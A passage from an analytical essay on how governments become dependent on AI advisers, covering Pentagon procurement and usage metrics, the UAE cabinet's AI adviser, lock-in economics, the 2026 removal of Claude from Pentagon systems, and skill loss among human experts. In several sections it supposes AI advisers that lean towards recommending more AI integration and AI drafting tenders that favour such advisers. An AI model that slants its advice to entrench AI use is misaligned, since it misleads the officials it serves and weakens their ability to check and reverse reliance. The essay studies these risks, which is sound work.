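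A buyer's terms can also decide whether a government uses an AI system before anyone looks at its results. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on military use, yet the General Services Administration expanded its deal with the company in October 2026, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes Pentagon guidance that adds "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" to contracts and gives vendors 15 business days to respond when notified of a suspect output. Truth-seeking here means factual accuracy and admitting uncertainty, so this term does concern results.

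### Pilots

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, recommends an approach called "scan, pilot, scale". Departments would look for promising uses of AI, try them quickly on a small scale, and extend the successful ones across the public sector. This fits premise 3 well, because departments can measure a pilot's results before they commit to a system.

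A trial that compares work with and without AI, as most of the British ones did, can't be used to choose between two advisers that differ in how much AI they recommend. Trial results also don't always decide what a government does next. Redbox lost out partly to a free alternative, so price and availability affected the choice.

### Budget holders

The Pentagon has an explicit rule for keeping and dropping AI systems. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, includes these deadlines:

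| Deadline | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| Within 7 days | Officials who refuse a data request from the chief digital and AI office must justify the refusal |
| Within 30 days of a model's public release | The department should be able to field the model |
| By 8 February 2026 | Each service, command and agency names at least three AI projects to speed up |
| By 9 April | The AI office sets benchmarks for model "objectivity" |
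| By 8 July | Contracts for AI services start to include "any lawful use" terms |
| By 9 July | Seven leading projects, including the chatbot platform GenAI.mil, give first demonstrations |
| Every month | Project leaders report progress, including how fast they deploy |

The ability to field new models within 30 days and the objectivity benchmarks are each to be a "primary procurement criterion". Once systems are in use, the AI office measures their usage and "mission impact", and these metrics are to be the main basis for deciding which capabilities to give more money and which to retire. An official order therefore requires something close to premise 3. But one of the two metrics is usage, which is much easier to count than impact.

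The published figures for GenAI.mil mostly measure usage. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official, James Mazol, on its growth. At the start of the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, and the models available to them included some that military laboratories had built. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day.

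Even these counts are uncertain. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the platform had already reached 1.7 million users by early July, so either growth had stalled or Mazol was repeating an old figure. A day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a larger number for a single week. A platform's total users cannot be fewer than its users in one week, so the officials must have been counting different things or using figures from different dates. If the department funds systems by usage, such discrepancies could decide which ones it keeps.

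In FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*, former Defense Department official Savan Kong argues that usage figures do not show whether an AI system's answers were right. Kong cites a CNN report about a chatbot that mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for parts of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a formal intelligence report, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship before officials examined the report closely. If officials judged the chatbot by usage, those queries would count in its favour. Kong also expects budget holders to choose measures that show results quickly, because the benefits of a good maintenance model may take months to appear while the invoice arrives every month.

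Judging advisers by usage can favour those that recommend more integration, because connecting another database or building another agent (a program that carries out tasks with some independence) tends to raise usage even if nothing improves. Suppose two advisers save officers the same amount of time, but the pro-integration adviser's recommendations lead to 30 queries a week and the other's to 20. If the budget holder rewards usage, that ratio of 1.5 is enough in the earlier model for pro-integration advice to take over most of the work within eight reviews. This effect depends on the extra queries going to the adviser that gave the advice. If they went to a rival on the same platform, only the platform and the rival would gain.

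Usage charges, by contrast, give agencies a reason to use less AI. Under the $1 offers, an agency paid the same however much its staff used a tool. GSA (2026) announced a replacement deal for ChatGPT that starts on 1 October, lasts 27 months and charges for usage at a 50 per cent discount. Under that deal, a recommendation that leads to more queries costs the agency more, although it also earns the vendor more. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that AI "is getting put into everything" and that the department lacks the computing capacity for it. Stanley wanted to cut costs by using models of the right size for each job. A budget holder trying to cut costs might prefer an adviser that recommends less AI.

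Paying vendors for results removes some of these problems but can add another. According to Kong, the Pentagon's AI office began a pilot in September 2026 that pays AI vendors only for the costs they eliminate. Officials want lower costs, but planners kept on as a fallback are also a cost, so a vendor paid this way could earn more by recommending that the ministry let them go.

Hegseth also ordered a funding review of exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. The review directly favours AI integration, whatever any adviser recommends. Officers who wanted to practise planning without the software, to check that they still could, might have to defend the budget for it.

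### Everyday users

Users can choose between AI tools far more often than procurement offices can, provided they have more than one. GenAI.mil gave its users little choice for most of its first nine months. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. In June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that it would arrive in early July. ChatGPT and Grok joined only on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. ChatGPT took nearly seven months to go from announcement to use, far longer than a 30-day target, though that target applies to new models, not new vendors.

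Users can immediately judge whether an AI system is fast and convenient, but they may never learn whether its recommendation was the best one available. The military also reports success in terms of speed. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick describes an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. His team built it with soldiers, asked the cyber officers involved to help spread it, and relies on trained "champions" to take such tools to other units. These tools spread because they save time, and soldiers do much of the work of spreading them.

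Opinions of GenAI.mil as a whole were more mixed in its early months, but the department still expanded it. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never Heard Of*, some users liked it for memos and slides, while others doubted that it improved on the military's earlier AI tools.

Habit may make users less likely to switch AI tools over time. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted by FedScoop, thinks the OneGov offers may tie agencies to one product through behaviour, even if not technically, because people find switching such a nuisance. The first tool to arrive would then have an advantage unrelated to the quality of its advice. But in a Thomson Reuters survey that FedScoop also cites, 27 per cent of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

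### Rival states

A government may also keep a technology because it fears falling behind others. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism called military-economic adaptationism. Some ways of organising a society around technology make it richer or stronger than its rivals. The stronger societies then expand or are imitated, while those that refuse a useful technology lose ground and may have to adopt it to survive. The arrangements that survive this competition may not be the ones people would have preferred.

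The mechanism has limits, which Dafoe calls scope conditions, and the main one is the scale of analysis. Competition may leave little room for choice over long periods and across many societies, but politics and individual decisions can still determine what people use in a single office or a single decade. The mechanism is therefore less convincing as an explanation of whether a ministry renews one adviser or another. It also requires competition strong enough to harm those that decline the technology.

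Wars are rare, so from year to year officials respond to the competition they expect. Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race and says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament". *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) warns that other governments could see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own.

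Competing governments can see their rivals' adoption of AI more easily than its benefits. A foreign ministry of defence can read that 1.7 million Americans have used GenAI.mil, but it cannot easily find out whether their plans improved. It may therefore adopt AI too, without evidence that it helps. Fear of rivals gives governments a reason to use AI, but not necessarily to prefer an adviser that recommends more integration over one that recommends less.

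### A cabinet adviser without rivals

The United Arab Emirates has brought AI advice closer to its leaders than most governments have. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of proposals and make recommendations based on approved sources. The cabinet also approved a system that uses agentic AI to help issue its decisions. Experts quoted in *Emirati experts* (2026), from the state news agency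 WAM, said the adviser would support ministers without replacing their judgement.

Much less is known about how ministers use it. The announcements give no figures on how often they follow or reject its recommendations, or on how the decisions turned out. The closest available result is from an earlier project to use AI in drafting laws, which sped up the process by "up to 70 percent", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System*. That figure measures only speed, and "up to" leaves the typical saving unclear. The government considered its use of AI successful, and then extended AI advice to federal boards and state enterprises.

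The UAE does not appear to have chosen between rival advisers. The 32 specialists presumably divide the work instead of competing for it. The push for more AI also comes from the country's leaders. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* describes a cabinet framework that sets a target of at least 50 per cent for the federal government's shift to agentic AI, with ministers leading the teams responsible. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that the country unveiled another platform, FedAI, in November. If the UAE became dependent on AI, orders from its leaders would explain this better than a choice among rival advisers.

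Political aims can also sustain AI projects that produce few results. In September 2025, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security) that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had used AI more to consolidate power than to benefit the public. By their account, the department had saved little money and had few successful examples of automation.

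### Amending premise 3

Premise 3, on retention, could still be true by definition in all these cases, because the score is whatever measure officials actually use. If an agency chooses on price, price is the score. But then the problem is with premise 2, because recommending more AI does not make an adviser cheaper or its vendor's terms more acceptable.

The documented cases fit a two-stage account. Governments first adopt AI systems mostly because the systems are available, cheap and offered on acceptable terms. They then tend to keep and expand the ones that people use heavily or that seem to save time. Measured results affect these decisions where somebody collects them and has the authority to act on them.

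At the first stage, a leaning towards AI can spread only by accident, as colour came along with size in Sober's toy. The few companies that could afford $1 offers might happen to sell models that favour AI or models that are sceptical of it, and agencies would get either leaning along with the discount. At the second stage, a leaning towards AI can help an adviser directly, because advice to integrate AI tends to increase usage. The argument about selection is therefore more plausible for the Pentagon's funding rule than for the OneGov offers.

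Governments can also expand an AI system's role without comparing it with rivals. Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* that governments usually buy AI to supply "intelligence" in general, which creates pressure to delegate more to it. A ministry that buys software for scheduling trains would need a new contract to plan troop movements, but if it has a general adviser, officers can start asking about troop movements without giving any rival a chance to bid.

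The second stage also depends on several suppliers remaining in the market. Toh and Mullins (2026) recall in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the US military handed more and more weapons development to companies, expecting competition to make it faster and cheaper. After the Cold War, the industry consolidated into a few dominant firms, competition dwindled and costs did not fall. If the market for AI advisers went the same way, governments would have to choose among advisers with fewer different leanings.

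### Whether governments adopt too little

Vaintrob argues that the American government has adopted AI too slowly. In April 2025, the share of job listings that were AI-related was four times as large in the private sector as in the public sector. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were further behind. Vaintrob blames scarce technical staff, old computer systems, slow procurement, legal burdens and poor incentives, since officials who try something new take a risk and gain little if it works.

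If Vaintrob is right about incentives, officials may give poor ratings to AI advisers that recommend integrating more AI into government. An official who would be blamed for a failed AI project has reason to prefer an adviser that recommends hiring two more planners instead. Selection would then work against advisers that recommend integration, or would have little effect because agencies would so rarely change systems. Slow procurement could also protect an AI system already in use, since a rival would have to get through the same approvals.

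Adoption has sped up a great deal since Vaintrob wrote, at least in the number of users, and the growth of GenAI.mil is the clearest example. But Vaintrob distinguishes between giving employees AI assistants and restructuring how an institution works, and user counts mostly measure the first. An army in which half a million people use a chatbot every day could still run its supply system much as before.

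Vaintrob also worries about a late rush, in which an agency that has put off AI for years adopts it in a crisis, with little time to test it or build its own expertise. A rush could create dependence quickly, but selection among advisers would contribute very little because there would be so few rounds of choice. Vaintrob prefers gradual adoption because it gives agencies time to test systems and develop safeguards, but it also allows more rounds of selection. Which is safer for a ministry depends on whether it uses the extra time to measure the right things. Vaintrob acknowledges that even steady adoption could backfire if it made officials less alert to the risks, or made them want more automation than government can handle safely.

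### What survives when a model is replaced

Premise 4 depends on what a new adviser takes over from the old one. Some of what survives the change would pass on a tendency to recommend AI. The rest would only make officials rely on having some kind of AI.

According to Garland, an agency can easily move text, chats and documents from one vendor to another. It generally cannot move models adapted to its work, searchable indexes built from its files or custom agents, because these depend on the vendor's platform. The agency may own them, but Garland compares them to car parts that fit only one chassis. Losing them makes switching expensive, so the agency may keep the same model, along with the model's leaning.

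Prompts and written instructions are among the things a government can move from one AI system to another, and they can carry a tendency to recommend certain options. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that Grok offers "reusable playbooks", which the War Department hopes will help preserve institutional knowledge. If a logistics playbook contains the line "first check whether software could do this task", any model that follows it will recommend software more often, even if it would otherwise have suggested more drivers. By July 2026, GenAI.mil supported more than 100,000 custom agents. The agents may be hard to move, but their owners can probably copy the instructions into another product.

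Records of past decisions could have a similar effect. The Emirati adviser will connect new topics to relevant earlier cabinet decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). If ministers had approved a series of AI projects on an old model's advice, a new model would find those projects among its precedents and might recommend another for consistency.

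Requirement documents could spread an adviser's tendency further than playbooks, because they affect which adviser the government buys next. Suppose the ministry asks its current adviser to draft the tender for a successor, and the draft requires bidders to connect every depot. A vendor whose adviser would have recommended leaving some depots on paper has to change its product or lose the contract. No documented case of this is known. But Edwards reports that the Pentagon is piloting AI agents to automate parts of its process for authorising new software, so AI already helps with some of the paperwork that determines what the military can use.

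A tendency can also pass from model to model through training, as may have happened with some of OLMo 3's habits. Even if a ministry deleted every old prompt, it could still buy a successor that had learned the tendency from its predecessor's writing.

Data formats mainly keep a government reliant on software. Once the depots' stock records are in a form that only software can read, the ministry needs software, whether or not its next adviser prefers it. The records also change which advice is right, because connecting another depot costs less when the others are already connected. Even a neutral adviser would then recommend integration more often. This wouldn't count as a bias toward integration, because a rival adviser facing the same depots would recommend it too.

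Workflows and staff habits can preserve reliance on AI when a government changes models, and some also preserve a bias towards AI. If every request goes to an AI before it reaches a planner, changing the model leaves that order in place and the planners still get less practice, but this doesn't bias the answers. If officers have learned to ask "which system could handle this?" instead of "how should we do this?", they are more likely to get an answer that favours AI, whichever model they ask.

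*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agency that changes vendors may also change what its AI system notices, downplays or misses. The AI-first strategy encourages switching by requiring modular designs, in which another company can replace one part without the main contractor's help. This makes agencies less likely to depend on one system, but does little to stop them depending on AI in general.

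No known study has measured how much of an adviser's leaning towards AI survives when a government changes models. The paired-question test described earlier could measure this. Suppose a ministry's old adviser leans 10 points towards AI, and a new model leans 2 points without the old prompts and playbooks but 7 points with them. The old prompts and playbooks would then have restored 5 of the 8 points removed by changing the model, and the ministry could remove most of the remaining leaning by rewriting them.

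## When reliance becomes hard to reverse

A ministry could rewrite its old prompts in a few weeks, but it might need years to replace planners who have retired. Premise 5 is that each step of integration makes going back harder, and that the score leaves out this difficulty. Economists have studied the first half of the premise for decades, mostly in markets for machines and software. The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 is a rare case of a government trying to stop using an AI system.

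### Increasing returns

Some technologies become more useful to each new user as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that with increasing returns, minor accidents can lock an economy into one technology, which need not be the best. In an early version of the model, from Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Half prefer one and half the other, but everyone also gains from choosing what earlier arrivals chose.

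Suppose a government's offices choose in turn between planning with AI and planning by hand. Half of them value AI at 10 and working by hand at 5, and the other half value them the other way around. Each office that chooses a method makes it worth 2 more to the next office, because it adds shared records, experienced colleagues and tested routines. The first offices follow their own preferences. But once AI leads by three offices, its lead is worth 6 to the next office, which outweighs the 5-point preference some offices have for working by hand. From then on every office chooses AI. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the model, describes such a lead as a point of no return.

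If the two kinds of office arrive at random, each method is equally likely to win by getting three offices ahead, which takes nine choices on average. An early lead of one office raises AI's chance of winning from one half to two thirds, and a lead of two raises it to five sixths.

Returning to work by hand also gets more expensive as AI's lead grows. When AI leads by three offices, a subsidy of just over 1 would be enough for the next office that prefers working by hand to do so. When it leads by twenty, the subsidy would have to exceed 35.

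In another of Arthur's examples, increasing returns lead to a bad outcome. The first user would get a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. Both improve with use, but B improves faster and would be better for everyone if more than thirty people used it. People who look only at current payoffs all choose A, so nobody ever adopts B.

Arthur thought real cases usually had a simpler history. People adopt a technology that suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and their equipment have adapted to the technology. One example is the narrow gauge of British railways. The defence ministry could end up in the same position. Connecting the depots makes sense while the network is safe, but becomes a burden if an enemy learns how to cut the network.

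### Whether lock-in does harm

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis accept path dependence, the idea that past choices restrict later ones. But they doubt that it often leaves people worse off than they could have been, and they divide it into three degrees to show how much anyone claiming such harm has to prove.

| Degree | What it means | How it could apply to the depots |
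|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice is costly to undo, but it was a good choice | Officials count the cost of undoing the connection, and connecting still comes out ahead |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | An enemy later cuts the network by a method that nobody had thought of |
| Third | People knew, or could have found out, that a better choice was feasible | An officer shows that keeping ten planners would be worth the money, but the score ignores them and the ministry lets them go |

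Only the third degree of path dependence involves a mistake that somebody could have avoided. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers prove the two weaker degrees, which are common, and readers then accept the third as well.

Their main example is the contest between Betamax and VHS, two formats for home video recorders. Sony's Betamax came first and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The two formats were technically very similar, but VHS used a larger cassette that could record for longer, and within months of its American launch in 1977 it was outselling Betamax. On this account, buyers got what they wanted, and Betamax's early lead did not lock them in. Many people still believe that Betamax was better and that VHS won by getting ahead early, and the online restatement of Arthur's model still lists VHS as an inferior technology that won.

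Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that markets can remedy Arthur's bad outcome, because whoever owns technology B can pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money once it becomes popular. If nobody knows that B would be better, A can still win, but that is only second-degree path dependence. Third-degree path dependence requires that somebody knows B would be better, or could find out, and that nobody manages to profit from that knowledge.

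This remedy helps less when the choice is between AI and human planners. AI companies own their models and can subsidize early adoption, as they in effect did with the $1 offers to American agencies. But nobody owns the skill of planning a troop movement by hand, so no company would earn back the cost of maintaining it.

Other economists are less confident about markets. Farrell and Klemperer conclude in *Coordination and Lock-In* that competition between incompatible networks is unstable at first and later tips to monopoly, after which new firms often find it too hard to enter. They also think firms probably make their products incompatible too often, because incompatibility can be more profitable.

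Governments may be even worse than markets at correcting their mistakes. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued this in a 2000 article that applied the idea of increasing returns to politics. A firm that keeps an inferior method can lose customers to a rival, but a ministry usually has no rival, and its results are so hard to measure that officials may not learn from them. Politicians also care most about what happens before the next election, so a minister has less reason to pay for a manual fallback that would mostly benefit a successor. And people who design political institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, to bind those who come after them.

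The claim that dependence on AI advisers can arise without intent does not require a bad decision, because a good choice can also lead to dependence. The stronger claim, that selection leaves states worse off, requires third-degree path dependence, in which officials leave out a cost they could have counted and counting it would have changed their decision. Some of the cost is easy to foresee. A ministry can find out how many of its planners will retire in five years and how long a plan takes without software. It cannot so easily predict how often it will need to plan without software.

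### When users can no longer check the work

Arthur's users know how well each technology performs. People who delegate work to AI may gradually lose the ability to tell, according to a model in Hila (2026), *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*. It gives the benefit of delegating as:

U = P(n)/C + rn

n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort needed to get them, and r is the benefit each user gets from each other user who makes the same choice. In Arthur's version, the benefit rises with n. In Hila's version, quality falls once delegation passes a certain level, because errors spread and people become worse at evaluating results.

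Suppose an office working by hand spends 30 hours on a plan that scores 90 for quality, or 3 points an hour. With AI, it spends 10 hours on a plan that scores 80, or 8 points an hour. As more offices delegate, the quality of the plans falls to 50. That is still 5 points an hour, so each office keeps delegating, even without counting the benefit of doing what other offices do. But the plans are now much worse than the ones the office used to write. Hila describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each user does what is individually best and all of them end up worse off.

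The model is conceptual and has no data behind it, and it assumes the fall in quality. AI that keeps improving could outpace the errors. But if the assumption holds, it affects the adviser's score as well as how hard it is to leave. Officers who can no longer recognise a bad plan would keep giving the adviser good scores, so the ministry would not discover that it had a reason to leave.

Buyers may also check less because they have little use for what they find. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a buyer that monitors its AI vendor to collect evidence of harm and demand a remedy. The harder it is to switch vendors, the less this evidence is worth, because the buyer cannot credibly threaten to leave. In a worked example, evidence keeps half its value when switching is fairly easy, and the chance of harm is 27 per cent. When switching is hard, evidence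 keeps a tenth of its value, so the buyer monitors about a third as much, the vendor does less to prevent harm, and the chance of harm rises to 37 per cent. These figures are also illustrative, but the mechanism suggests that a locked-in ministry would have less reason to find out how lock-in was harming it.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Unlike markets, governments can break lock-in by ordering everyone to stop using a product at the same time. The US Defense Department did this with Claude in 2026.

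Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Until early 2026, it provided the only AI system that could operate in the department's classified cloud, Manson and Eastland reported in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk*. Analysts used Claude partly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that organises intelligence and helps identify targets.

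The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was not about Claude's performance, which impressed officials, according to Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. It refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that summarises a later court opinion.

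On 27 February Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces kept using Claude in the war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

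Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* describes how the deadline moved twice. The original deadline, six months after Hegseth's announcement, was 27 August. On 6 March the department's chief information officer issued a memo allowing 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. A nearly identical memo on 2 April restarted the count and moved it to 29 September. Orders also took time to pass down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own instruction on 21 May, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July.

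Contractors then had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a firm could depend on Anthropic without knowing it.

Many users did not want to stop using Claude. In March, a Reuters report carried by Military Times quoted an IT contractor saying the department's career technical staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some staff were delaying the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the two sides would settle.

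Other staff complied at once, and some returned to older tools. One official told Reuters that people were now, in some cases, using programs such as Microsoft Excel to query large datasets by hand, work that Claude had done before.

Estimates varied for how long a full replacement would take. One contractor said recertifying the affected systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, the head of the security company RunSafe, thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because it had used Anthropic's coding tool to create many of the platform's prompts and workflows.

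A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a replacement for Claude was the easy part. People had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

OpenAI announced a replacement deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the department signed agreements on 1 May with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. Kane and Chaudhry count an increase from one authorised vendor to eight, and point out that the department did not expand its capacity to evaluate the vendors' models to match.

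On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. In March, the contractor quoted by Reuters had called Claude the best and said Grok gave inconsistent answers. The rival models may have improved over the summer, but Michael also had reason to present the change as a success.

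On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic in its challenge to wider federal restrictions, as MeriTalk reports. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision, so the department could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (report republished by MyJoyOnline). Several people familiar with the matter had told the BBC that the department was still using Claude the week before, in analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They also said Claude was embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. The department did not explain the delay.

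### Leaving a supplier and leaving AI

If the October statement is accurate, the Pentagon took 220 days, or a little over seven months, to leave Anthropic. This was 39 days longer than Hegseth first allowed, but much shorter than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had expected certification to take. If so, reliance on a single AI system could be reversed, even when the system was in use in a war.

Exit was easier because the order came from the top of the department, several companies had capable models ready, and the military had used Claude for only about two years. A small country with one supplier and no comparable alternative might have taken much longer. Exit was possible in seven months, but the money spent and the work lost are unknown.

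Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Buying from several vendors would correct that mistake, but it would not end the department's dependence on AI. Most of the work Claude had been doing appears to have gone to ChatGPT, Grok and other models, so the department never had to find out whether it could do that work without AI.

The tasks that went back to Excel are the closest thing to a test of whether reliance can be reversed. They suggest that in March 2026 some staff could still do by hand what Claude had been doing, though Saunders described the change as a loss of productivity. Two years may be too short for an organisation to forget how it used to work, so the same change after ten years could turn out differently.

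Targeting would be a harder test. Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace of the first day in Iran was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Suppose a staff can still prepare 400 targets a day by hand, as it could before it used AI, but its commanders now expect 1,000. Without AI, the staff would fall short. Rising standards can therefore make a state dependent on AI even if its staff lose no skill.

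The case is also weak evidence about whether selection among advisers produced the integration. The Pentagon dropped an adviser it rated highly because it could not accept the supplier's conditions, whereas selection would have kept the adviser that scored well. Nothing in the public record shows that Claude had recommended more integration than a rival would have, or that the Pentagon adopted it for its advice about AI. The case does support the claim that integration makes an adviser harder to replace.

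### How people lose skills

A government that stopped using AI altogether would need people who can do the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the same is beginning to happen with AI agents, and that people lose some of the alertness they need to catch an agent's mistakes.

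The most direct evidence from professionals comes from medicine. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced doctors who had used AI assistance during colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When they worked without it, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in about 22 per cent of examinations, down from about 28 per cent before. This was a relative fall of 21 per cent.

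The study compared the months before AI was introduced with the months after and did not randomly assign doctors to use it, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the difference. It covered only 19 doctors, so it needs repeating in other hospitals before anyone applies the figure elsewhere. Searching an image for growths is also very different from planning a deployment.

Park and colleagues also cite a study in which students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 during practice sessions scored 17 per cent lower than others on an exam without it. The difference disappeared when students used a version that gave hints instead of answers. The students with unrestricted access had failed to learn something, whereas the doctors seem to have lost an ability they already had. A ministry could have both problems if its experienced planners get out of practice and its recruits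 never learn to plan.

Older research on airline pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. Pilots who had relied on automation for years could still handle the controls well, but 38 per cent failed basic tests of keeping track of the flight. Planning and supervising are more like keeping track of a flight than handling the controls.

Losing the people who teach a skill could be worse than losing practice at it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that AI takes over routine tasks first and leaves people the difficult exceptions. Junior staff used to learn on those tasks. The ministry's fifteen remaining planners might be excellent, but if software writes every ordinary plan, nobody will be ready to succeed them. The paper also warns of managers who can delegate work but cannot judge the outcome.

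### Two models of skill loss

How far skills fall may depend on where people start. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person's skill and the share of tasks they delegate to AI. Practice raises skill and delegation lowers it. The person delegates more when AI does better work and less when it does worse. If the share of delegated tasks were fixed, skill would settle at a single level. Because the share responds to results, nearly everyone ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation.

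How much a person can delegate without eventually losing the skill depends on how good the AI is. On a skill scale from 0 to 1, with the paper's default rate of forgetting, a person and an AI that both start at 0.5 have a limit of one third: the person eventually loses the skill if they delegate more than that share of tasks at the outset. If both start at 0.8, the limit is 11 per cent. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for a person of any given skill, a better AI never raises this limit and can lower it. A better AI can also lengthen the period during which delegation seems beneficial.

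This could mislead a ministry that judges by results, because its results would look best in the years when its planners were losing their skills. But the model describes individual learners, and nobody has fitted its parameters to a real workplace. It also assumes that anyone who keeps practising will eventually perform perfectly. That assumption fails if AI can plan better than any human ever could. In that case, a ministry that delegated everything would lose its ability to plan without AI, but its everyday plans would not get worse.

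Park and colleagues predict a stronger effect. In their model, people who have lost nearly all of a skill hardly recover it even after the AI is gone. This result depends on the assumption that people learn very slowly when they know very little. In their equation, someone with no skill relearns about 25 times more slowly than someone who has kept half. They include teaching but give it a very small effect. A real ministry could hire experienced planners from an ally or write a training course, and might recover much faster.

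The evidence for their version is thin. They fitted the rate of forgetting to one figure in each of four fields, which cannot show whether the rest of the model is right. They also fitted it to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, though much else changed in those schools between 2003 and 2022. Their simulations suggest that people who did a fifth of their tasks without AI would keep far more of their skill. The colonoscopy and student studies make that plausible but do not show that a fifth is the right amount.

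### A skill the US Navy brought back

States sometimes recover an ability after giving it up. In the late 1990s the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. Satellite positioning (GPS) was easier and far more accurate. The academy began teaching celestial navigation again in 2015 because naval officers feared that an enemy could jam or hack GPS.

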